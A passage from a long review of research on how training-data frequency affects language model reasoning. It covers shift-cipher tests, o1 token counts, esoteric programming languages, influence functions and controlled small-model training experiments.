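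McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Most of the effects appeared in these models too, although some models were too weak at a task to show a difference. Claude 3 decoded several rare shifts well, which suggests it used a more general method, but it still did unusually well on the common shift of 13. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step considerably raised its accuracy on ciphers but did not remove the effects of task frequency or output probability.

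More specific instructions can narrow the gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) evaluates a method that generates instructions for a task, and finds larger gains on rare shifts than on common ones, possibly because the instructions explain how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other. If so, rare shifts are hard partly because models tend to get this step wrong, and an instruction can correct it. But the gains were uneven. On a shift of 10, Llama 3.1 405B improved while GPT-4o got worse.

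### Why frequency may not be the whole cause

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues used public collections of text to estimate how common each task was. These estimates don't always match GPT-4's results. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained fewer forum posts and more explanations of ciphers, which usually use small shifts. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. Counting mentions of a task also misses some examples of it, because people often sort numbers in ascending order without naming the order.

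Common versions can have other advantages. Since 13 is half of 26, shifting forwards or backwards by 13 gives the same result. A model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer, and every encoded example also serves as an example of decoding. No other shift in the test has this property, including 1 and 3, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

The temperature function raises a different problem. Text written for international readers often gives a temperature in both units, so GPT-4 may have recalled some answers to the common version instead of calculating them. If so, the gap between the versions would partly reflect the difference between recall and calculation, and wouldn't isolate how frequency affects a single reasoning pattern, even though the same steps would solve both versions.

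These tests, like the letter-counting test on GPT-4, can't separate the effects of the data from those of the loss. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour probable answers, and that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on frequent tasks. Both tendencies are expected from next-token prediction, but a model trained on the same text with another objective might show them too. The tested models had also learned from instructions and human preferences after pretraining, and the experiments did not vary those stages.

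### A model trained to reason

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning on reasoning problems removes these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 some of the same tasks. It did much better than the earlier models on many of them, but output probability still affected its accuracy. On the shift cipher, its accuracy was 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable.

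Task frequency seemed to matter much less. On all five pairs of tasks, including first-letter and second-letter acronyms, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. But many of these scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting lists, every word began with "i", so o1 had to compare words beyond the first letter. It did substantially better at sorting these lists in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, the researchers used less probable sentences, and o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although it had done about equally well with both on ordinary sentences.

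Training for reasoning therefore closed much of the gap between common and rare tasks, but not all of it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may still favour common text as it writes each token, or that it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to plausible-looking answers. Either could produce the observed scores, and the researchers could not look for where errors began because OpenAI keeps o1's reasoning text hidden.

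### Token counts as a measure of difficulty

OpenAI reveals how many tokens o1 uses before it answers. On acronyms, o1 was 100% correct with first letters and 99.9% correct with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one, even though accuracy was nearly identical. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost the same.

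The length of a model's working can show that one case is harder than another even when the model is equally accurate on both. Suppose again that each line of working multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by 10, and that the model stops when the odds reach 100 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 1, it needs two lines. If they start at 1 to 1,000, it needs five. Both answers are then equally likely to be right, but the harder case takes three more lines.

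More direct support comes from Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, who tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and retrieved an item from a list. The researchers made the problems harder by increasing their size, n, and modelled the probability of a correct answer as

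p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the accuracy at the smallest sizes, p∞ is the level accuracy eventually falls to, and ν sets how quickly it falls. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, so the largest model could handle much longer lists. Even in correct answers, the number of tokens rose with problem size, roughly as a power of n.

The length curve changed little with model size. Larger models were more accurate but showed little sign of using fewer tokens, so accuracy and token count are not interchangeable measures. Laber and colleagues varied the size of the problems but not how common they were. Their result therefore supports token count as a general measure of difficulty, but it doesn't show that rarity causes longer answers.

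Token counts also include text that may contribute little to the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps of openly available models had minimal effect on their answers. A rare version of a task may also simply need more steps. Finding the second letter of a word can take slightly more work than finding the first, so the comparison between two shifts of almost equal size is cleaner than the one between acronyms.

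### Altered premises and reworded problems

Other early tests changed an assumption instead of choosing a naturally rare task. In the programming language Python, the first item in a list has position 0. Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to predict what Python code would do if the first position were 1, and compared the results with those for ordinary Python. McCoy and colleagues, whose own tasks did not overlap with these, report that models reliably did worse under altered assumptions. But an altered task is difficult in two ways, because it is rare and because the model must override the usual rule. Computing 7/5x + 31 has only the first difficulty, because ordinary text doesn't give that function a different answer.

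Researchers have also reworded familiar arithmetic word problems, or written new ones in the same style, to find out whether high scores depended on problems that models had already seen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites a comparison in which some models scored up to 8% higher on a popular set of school problems than on a newly written equivalent, and a test in which reordering multiple-choice options lowered accuracy by up to 13%. These results show that familiarity with particular questions can inflate a score. They are weaker evidence about how the frequency of a reasoning pattern affects performance, because the new problems require the same common patterns as the old ones.

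### Longer procedures

A model can also fail because a task is long, whether or not it is rare. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size and reported "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain difficulty. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could fail on such puzzles even when the prompt contained the full solution procedure. A lack of training examples of the procedure can't fully explain such a failure.

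The result started a dispute. Panda and colleagues describe follow-up work by Varela and colleagues (2025), which found that performance depended strongly on how the task was designed. In Quanta Magazine in July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results wrong, attributed them to a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article includes no new puzzle scores to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

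Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, interprets the same failures as a limit on how many steps training has taught a model to follow. In his view, newer models can follow more steps, but the improvement is uneven, and most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm. Bubeck and Kambhampati both trace the failures to training, but they disagree about whether newer training has removed the problem or only moved it to larger puzzles. Testing current models on much larger versions of the same puzzles would help decide between the two views.

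Panda and colleagues studied the effect of length with simpler material. Their prompts gave two numbers and a list of steps, and each step added, subtracted, multiplied or divided earlier results. They tested 15 openly available models with 1.5 billion to about 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on procedures with 95. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, two of the largest models, each lost over 55 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about a further 24 points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the latest one.

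Some of this decline would occur even if every step were equally easy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 5 steps correctly 95% of the time but 95 steps only 38% of the time. Many responses also contained too few steps or no final answer, which suggests that errors in individual steps were not the only problem. The steps were not always simple either, because Panda and colleagues deliberately kept some long procedures that led to division by zero or unstable numbers.

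The study shows that models can score much lower on a longer version of a task for reasons unrelated to frequency, though it did not vary how common a procedure was. A fair paired test of a common and a rare version must therefore match the number of steps.

### Rare programming languages

The largest gap in a recent paired test is between common and rare programming languages. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in different languages. The strongest models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In five esoteric languages, which programmers invented mostly as curiosities, the best result was 11%, even though the prompts included each language's full documentation. Adding three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

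GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python. It has 2,028 for Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, and 86 for Befunge-98, in which the program moves around a two-dimensional grid. Models therefore very likely saw little of these two languages in training. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the performance gap reflects the models' lack of familiarity with them.

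However, the paired design is weaker here than in the cipher tests, because the same problem needs a different program in each language. Adding two numbers takes one short line of Python, while in Brainfuck the programmer must move values between memory cells one unit at a time. Sharma and Chopra describe the exotic syntax as a bigger source of difficulty than the lack of training text. The scores within the group also don't follow the project counts. The best result was 11% on Befunge-98 and 6% on Brainfuck, although Brainfuck has over 20 times as many projects. Whitespace, with 125 projects, got 0%. The test shows that skill in Python doesn't transfer easily to very different languages, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the languages' rarity and how much from their design.

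The gap almost disappears for the strongest model when it can run code. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* tested models as agents that could edit files, run programs and submit each solution up to three times to hidden tests. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that, on average over four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

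The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. They corrected these programs by running them, in effect converting a rare task into a common one. The agents also had more chances to test their work than the models in Sharma and Chopra's experiment, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using Python. The high scores show that GPT-5.4 can solve the problems, but not that it writes rare languages as easily as common ones.

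McCoy and colleagues anticipated this kind of solution for their own tasks, where a short program handles every shift or linear function equally well. None of these 2026 studies repeats their comparison of probable and improbable answers, so it is unclear how much of the gap McCoy's team measured on o1 persists in the newest models.

### Consistency on easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether 18 models could answer easy questions consistently. Their benchmark contains 544 questions in groups of four. Each group has one original question and three close variants that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Some questions use only text, while others ask about an image, for example, how many coffee mugs in it have no steam rising from them.

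The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the models' average fell to 86%. Faisal identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the best model on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. All five models answered correctly at least once in every group, so their failures came from inconsistency.

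Most of the drop to 86% could come from requiring several correct answers instead of one, rather than from trouble with the variants. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. Models also fail more often on this benchmark than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

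The best models have nearly closed the gap on single tries, but a smaller problem of consistency remains. The remaining errors give little evidence that the frequency of text matters. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and longer reasoning helped much less on those questions than on questions about text and symbols. The category closest to McCoy and colleagues' work consists of instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output, for example by avoiding a usual format. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how common each variant was, so even this category doesn't test frequency directly.

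### Questions without one right answer

All these tasks have a correct answer, but much everyday reasoning only reaches conclusions that are more or less likely. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 inferences of this kind for *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. In one, the conclusion is that water became contaminated after a drought. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each one 30 times.

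People and models largely agreed on conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely. They diverged on uncertain ones because the models seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale. The models' ratings also varied less than people's on almost every question. A new group of participants closely reproduced the original human ratings, so careless answers probably don't explain the difference.

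This may be compatible with the prediction that a model trained with cross-entropy reproduces the spread of its data, because that prediction concerns the text in the training data, and people seldom write down numerical estimates of such everyday events. Later training may also have narrowed the models' answers. The comparison of variation is also limited because the human ratings came from different people, while each model answered the same question repeatedly. One person asked 30 times might vary little too. The models' avoidance of middle ratings is harder to dismiss, because it also appears when Kamath and colleagues compare the median human rating with a model's median rating.

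## Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers testing GPT-4 and o1 could only estimate how common a task was in training. The training text of a few other models is public, so researchers can search it for the words in a question or calculate which documents made an answer more likely.

### Counting terms in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues made an early count of this kind in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of English text. They then asked three models trained on the Pile to add, multiply and convert units of time. The largest was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The multiplication test had 5,000 questions, each multiplying a number below 100 by one from 1 to 50.

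With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 36% of the multiplication questions correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on questions whose first number was among the most frequent tenth in the Pile, its training data, than on those whose first number was among the least frequent tenth. On addition, it scored 88% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, so the gap did not arise simply because the model had never seen them. When GPT-J converted decades to years with eight examples in the prompt, it scored 99.6% and the gap disappeared, perhaps because the task only requires adding a zero.

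Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended the counting from numbers to phrases. They collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its correct answer, and counted the documents in the Pile that contain both. They used these counts to estimate the probability of the answer phrase given the question phrase, then compared the estimates with the Pythia models' probabilities for the same phrases using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

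On 10,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, the correlation was above 0.35 and grew with model size. On the knowledge questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it was above 0.25 but shrank as models grew. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation on translation or on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They conclude that models rely more on memorisation for facts and more on generalisation for reasoning.

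The evidence about facts is stronger than the evidence about reasoning. Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the lack of a correlation there is weak evidence about successful reasoning. Phrase pairs are also a poor measure of how common a method is, because two problems can need the same steps without sharing any phrases. In another experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to use phrases that were more or less common in the pretraining text. The common phrasing raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 29.8% to 36.4%. On GSM8K, the instruction-trained version scored 7.9% with the uncommon phrasing and 6.3% with the common phrasing. However, the GSM8K difference is small, and rewriting a prompt changes more than its phrase counts.

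### Frequency and internal representations

Frequency is also related to how a model stores what it has learned. When a model reads "France", it computes a long list of numbers that represents the word in context. To predict "Paris" as the capital, it must turn this list into another one. For some relations, a single linear formula, o = Ws + b, approximates this step in nearly every case. Here s is the list for the country, o is the list for the capital, and W and b are the same for all countries. For other relations, no single linear formula works well.

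Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for such formulas in GPT-J and two OLMo models, using 25 kinds of factual relation that covered 10,488 terms. They tested each formula by using it to edit the representation of one subject, for example so that the model would name a different musician's instrument, and measured how often the edit worked. In the OLMo models, the success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the two terms of a relation occurred together in training, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

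Edits worked over 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. Whether a model reached this count early or late in training made no difference. But a model can answer well without a linear formula. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average and edits worked in just 44% of cases.

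Recalling one of these relations takes a single step and is much simpler than following a reasoning pattern. Still, the result suggests that frequent exposure may help a model form one rule that covers many cases, as well as raising its accuracy on individual cases.

### Why a correlation does not show cause

Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply, so GPT-J could do better on common numbers even if their frequency had no effect. For example, 10 × 37 only requires adding a zero, while 87 × 37 requires several partial products. Size can't explain why GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between 24 and 23, but other differences might, since 24 has more factors and appears in more multiplication tables. Razeghi and colleagues state that they make no causal claim and may not have ruled out every alternative explanation.

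Facts raise the same difficulty. Text that often mentions Paris and France together also contains many related statements, from which a model might infer that Paris is the capital of France. Deleting the sentences that mention both and retraining can show whether the model needed them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that mentioned both terms of each fact they tested. For less common terms, they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the two.

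On facts whose two terms had occurred together at least ten times, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model missed 261 of the facts that the first had answered correctly, about 40%, and got some new ones right. The deleted sentences therefore mattered for many facts but were unnecessary for most of those the first model answered correctly. The filter may have missed some mentions under other names, and a model can also pick a plausible answer from the choices offered. Experiments that set the frequency of each name in advance allow a cleaner test.

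### How influence functions work

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. Unlike counting, they don't require researchers to decide in advance which words matter. Retraining the model without each document in turn would measure each document's effect directly, but it would require one training run per document.

The derivation, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, begins with a model whose parameters θ minimise the average training loss L. Suppose training had added a small weight ε to the loss ℓ(z) on document z. At the new minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter) would be zero:

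∇L(θ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. If f is the log-probability of the answer, the influence of the document is

I(z) = ∇f · dθ/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

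A positive value means that the document makes the answer more likely.

In an invented example, a model with only two parameters, a and b, answers a question about the slope of a line. Raising a increases the log-probability of the answer at a rate of 2, and raising b increases it at a rate of 1. Document A, a page of unrelated calculations, pushes a upwards with strength 3. Document B, a short program for computing slopes, pushes b upwards with strength 1. The curvature is 12 along a and 0.5 along b.

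| Document | Gradients only | Gradients and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| A, unrelated calculations | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| B, program for slopes | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/0.5 = 2 |

A looks six times as influential as B when only gradients are compared, but including curvature makes B four times as influential as A. High curvature along a means that moving a would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the training text, so including A in training shifts a very little. Few other documents constrain b, so b moves more easily. If the training set holds 1,000 documents, removing one corresponds to ε = −1/1,000, so removing B should lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.002.

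The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute. A method called K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer separately by combining two small matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million. EK-FAC refines the method by correcting the estimated curvature in each direction.

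Real training stops before reaching an exact minimum, and the Hessian often has no stable inverse. Researchers therefore estimate instead how the parameters would shift if a document gained weight while the model's predictions and parameters had to stay close to their current values. A high score is evidence about a document's effect, but it doesn't directly predict what retraining without that document would do.

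### Facts and procedures in two Cohere models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues made the most detailed use of the method on reasoning in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions were two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and slopes of lines through two points. The larger model received the same slope questions and linear equations. The researchers chose types of reasoning on which the models scored at least 80%.

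They then scored 5 million sequences of 512 tokens, about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled from across pretraining. The scores estimated each sequence's influence on the full response, including the working. To compare short and long responses, they divided each score by the response's information content in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability.

| Finding | 7B model | 35B model |
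|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer among the 500 most influential sequences | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer among the 500 most influential sequences | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method for slopes among the 100 most influential sequences | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For reasoning questions, the researchers counted an answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents. For factual questions, they expected to find a smaller share of the larger model's answers because its questions were more obscure, such as what year a particular library opened.

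Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning than on factual answers. Total influence also varied less among reasoning questions than among factual ones, and both differences were clearer in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues infer that the models draw on more general documents when they reason. In the larger model, however, the top documents supplied a greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts. The researchers suggest that memorising a fact may take many repetitions, but say that noise could also explain the result. For one reasoning question, the most influential document was unrelated to the prompt.

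Ruis and colleagues use "procedural knowledge" to mean information about how to reach a solution that applies to many questions of the same type. A document may describe the procedure in general terms or apply it to other numbers. For questions about slopes, they found seven documents with code and thirteen with equations for the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Sequences from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared ten times as often near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the training data, and other sources of code appeared twice as often. The same kinds of text were also overrepresented among the sequences that made the responses less likely, so the rankings don't show that adding any kind of code improves reasoning.

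The scores of all 5 million sequences were often correlated between two questions of the same type. In an online account of the study, Ruis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 for two questions with identical steps and layout but different numbers, and 0.55 for a pair with the same mathematical task but different layouts. Pairs of factual questions had an average correlation of 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one.

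Similar wording can produce such correlations by itself, because similar responses have similar gradients and so give similar scores to every document. Ruis and colleagues tested for this with 20 control questions per model that resembled the others but needed no reasoning or recall. Most of these showed no correlation, although one pair reached 0.38. A shared procedure therefore seems to contribute to the correlations beyond similarities in wording and layout. But the researchers found no evidence of transfer from one type of reasoning to another, and correlations between linear equation questions averaged only 0.16. The procedures are narrow methods for particular tasks, rather than broad patterns such as checking a result or working backwards.

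The absence of answers from the 500 most influential sequences is more informative for two-step calculations than for slopes and linear equations. A search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step calculations, all outside the top 500. Those answers were therefore in the training data but had comparatively little influence. For slopes and linear equations, the same search found answers to only three steps, so their absence from the top 500 may mean that the sample contained few of them. The researchers consider it unlikely that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample, because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant.

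These findings are compatible with the strong effect of number frequency in GPT-J, since a model can learn a procedure from many documents and still carry it out more accurately on numbers that were common in its training data. The GPT-J test was also harder. GPT-J had to give each product immediately and was usually wrong, while Ruis and colleagues used written working and calculations that the models could usually do.

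### Tracing mathematics and code in fine-tuning data

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 problems with long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then estimated how each example affected the average log-probability of 100 correct answers.

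Hard mathematics problems had the most influence on mathematics and also helped with code. Easy programming problems had the most influence on code. The researchers then replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, and retrained the model. Its score rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. These gains support the ranking, but they amount to only about three of the AIME's 30 problems and six of LiveCodeBench's roughly 400.

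Kou and colleagues also estimated the influence of individual sentences by deleting them from an example and recalculating its score. Sentences about trying another approach after reaching the correct answer, a habit other researchers have called overthinking, had positive influence on both mathematics and code. The most influential tokens were logical connecting words in mathematics and syntax marks in code. The retraining experiment changed the difficulty of whole problems, so it doesn't test whether these sentences or tokens cause better reasoning.

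### Checking influence scores by retraining

Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing highly ranked documents from small fine-tuning sets. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. Perplexity was 22.15 after removing 300 random documents, 22.45 after removing the 300 ranked highest by a method that doesn't use curvature, and 23.05 after removing the 300 ranked highest by EK-FAC. In further tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing influential documents also lowered accuracy more than random removal did. These results show that the scores help identify documents that causally affect the model, but the checks covered only fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data behind the main findings.

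Two studies from late 2026 test the method on pretraining data, though with grammar and facts instead of reasoning. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical rules in five models with 67 million parameters. One rule determines whether "themselves" or "itself" is correct in a sentence such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." For each rule, they set aside sentences that contained the exact construction and selected the 60,000 most influential of those remaining, about 2.5% of the training text. They then retrained each model without the selected sentences and compared it with one retrained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

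Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every rule in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one rule lowered accuracy on other rules by a median of only 0.3 points. The influential sentences often shared part of the construction's structure, as in "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." The researchers had set aside sentences with the exact construction, which made up a median of just 5.7% of the top 60,000. The largest losses tended to occur on rules that the models had barely learned, so some of these losses may reflect fragile habits rather than lost knowledge of grammar.

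Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find training text already known to be important. They removed all the sentences they could identify with a given property, retrained the model, and kept only test items that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct test sentence and on an incorrect version of it. They then counted how many of the top ten sentences for each item had the property, using models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

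The best results for four grammatical properties ranged from 30%, again for words like "himself", to 86%. For facts they were 35% in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia. For words like "himself", all of the top ten sentences from a simple search for matching words had the property. The search did worse than the best influence method on two of the other three properties and on facts. Of the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% mentioned both terms, while 66% mentioned just one. Some of those sentences may have helped the model, because the deleted text included single mentions of less common terms. Others were fragments, such as a place and a date.

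The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Dai and colleagues show that a large group of influential sentences can matter even if few contain the exact construction, while Sindlinger and colleagues show that the first few sentences in a ranking may not contain the property a researcher is looking for. Influence functions can also miss redundancy. If a thousand pages explain how to calculate a slope, removing any one may change nothing, even though removing all of them would have an effect.

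This supports part of the account by Ruis and colleagues. Text that demonstrates a related structure can help a model with a case that the text doesn't contain, so documents about slopes could plausibly help with new slope questions. But if an answer is missing from the top 500 sequences, that doesn't show that the model learned nothing from text containing it. The comparison with factual questions is better evidence, since the same method did find many of those answers. Even so, the method's success varied widely between properties in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, so the method itself could explain part of the gap between facts and reasoning.

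Ruis and colleagues did not retrain Command R without the documents on slopes. To show that procedures in pretraining data drive this kind of reasoning, researchers would need to train one model without any of these documents and another without an equal amount of other, similar mathematical text, then compare the two. Experiments that edit mid-training data come closer to this design. Influence scores also don't measure how often a model would choose a method unprompted, because they estimate a document's effect on a response the model has already written.

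## Small models trained from scratch on controlled data

Influence functions only estimate the effect of a change in the training text. When a model is small enough, researchers can change one property of the text, keep everything else fixed and retrain it. If the original and retrained models differ by more than models trained on the same text with different random seeds, the change in the text caused the difference.

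Researchers can afford this design only with small models, typically under 200 million parameters, and it works best on artificial tasks. Experiments on small models can show that some property of the training text produces a habit, but showing that it does so in a large model requires separate evidence. Researchers also use this design to compare training objectives and to study reinforcement learning. The simplest experiments change only the text and keep next-token prediction as the objective.

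### From familiar names to correct comparisons

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* applies the design to questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres and France about 552,000, but France appears 211.5 million times in the OLMo-2 models' training text and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model that compares the areas answers Brazil, while one that picks the more familiar name or the country the question mentions first answers France.

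To tell these strategies apart, the researchers ask about every pair of countries in both orders and fit a logistic regression to the model's answers. It predicts the probability that the model picks the first country as

p = σ(w₀ + w₁ · log(count₁/count₂) + w₂ · log(area₁/area₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the counts are mentions in the training text so far. The fitted weight w₁ measures a preference for frequent names, and w₂ measures a preference for larger areas. The constant w₀ measures a preference for one position, because it has the same effect whichever countries are in the question. The researchers then remove each term in turn, refit the regression and record how much worse it predicts the model's answers. If the full regression predicted 90% of the answers and the version without counts predicted 82%, frequency would score 8 points. The term with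 the highest score indicates the dominant strategy at that point in training.

The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters for two passes over about 1 billion tokens. Models of this size did not learn the comparison from natural text alone, so the researchers replaced a small share of the text with correct comparison sentences in the same wording as the test.

| Comparison sentences | Picking the frequent name | Picking by position | Comparing areas |
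|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early, then fades | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.01% | Early, then fades | Lasts to the end | Never |
| 0.1% | Early, then fades | Short phase | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Early, then fades | No such phase | Within the first 1,000 steps |

Training lasted about 7,500 steps. In all four conditions, the frequency phase peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. The amount of task data had no visible effect on this phase, but it did determine whether the model moved on to the correct method. With only 0.01% task data, learning to compare areas would barely reduce the average loss. The threshold for this model lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the researchers tested no shares in between, and longer training might lower it.

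The successful models could have memorised the comparisons. To check, the researchers trained another model on data with 1% comparison sentences, leaving out a random fifth of the country pairs. Area came to predict the model's answers on the omitted pairs about as well as on the rest. Memorising pairs can't explain that result, but the model may have learned a ranking of countries from the remaining comparisons without storing any areas.

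Larger countries get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), but the tendency to pick the more frequently mentioned country also depends on some names being much more common than others. In the most skewed training mixture, the most-mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned. The researchers kept comparison sentences at 0.1% and evened out the mentions in the natural text, in the comparison sentences or in both, which cut the ratio to 11. Evening out the natural text made the frequency phase much weaker, and evening out both nearly removed it. The correct method also appeared earliest and most strongly in the fully even mixture.

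The same thing happened when the models compared the size of countries' economies. When they compared people's birth years, evening out the comparison sentences mattered more, perhaps because natural text mentions individual people too rarely to set the pattern. Researchers can only even out natural text by choosing different passages, so the even mixture contains less about American politics and more about small countries. This change of subject may also have affected the results.

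Even late in training on skewed text, the model was more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. McCoy and colleagues found a similar advantage for probable answers in GPT-4, but the researchers who trained this smaller model also chose its training text.

To see whether large models go through the same phases, the researchers ran the regression on saved copies of OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose training data contained no added comparison sentences. They used nine comparisons, including the age of universities and the box-office takings of films, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item in each. After 9 billion tokens of training, frequency was the largest model's dominant strategy in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine questions about the smaller item, where the familiar name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge of the answers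 doesn't explain the preference. Some tasks skipped a phase, but the remaining phases appeared in largely the same order.

By the end of pretraining, the largest model compared countries' areas correctly 84.5% of the time and the smallest 60.9%. The smallest was trained on 4 trillion tokens from the same collection, so model size seems to matter as well as the text. The researchers claim causal evidence only for their small models, because nobody retrained OLMo-2 on evened-out text.

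### Why steps help when related facts occur apart

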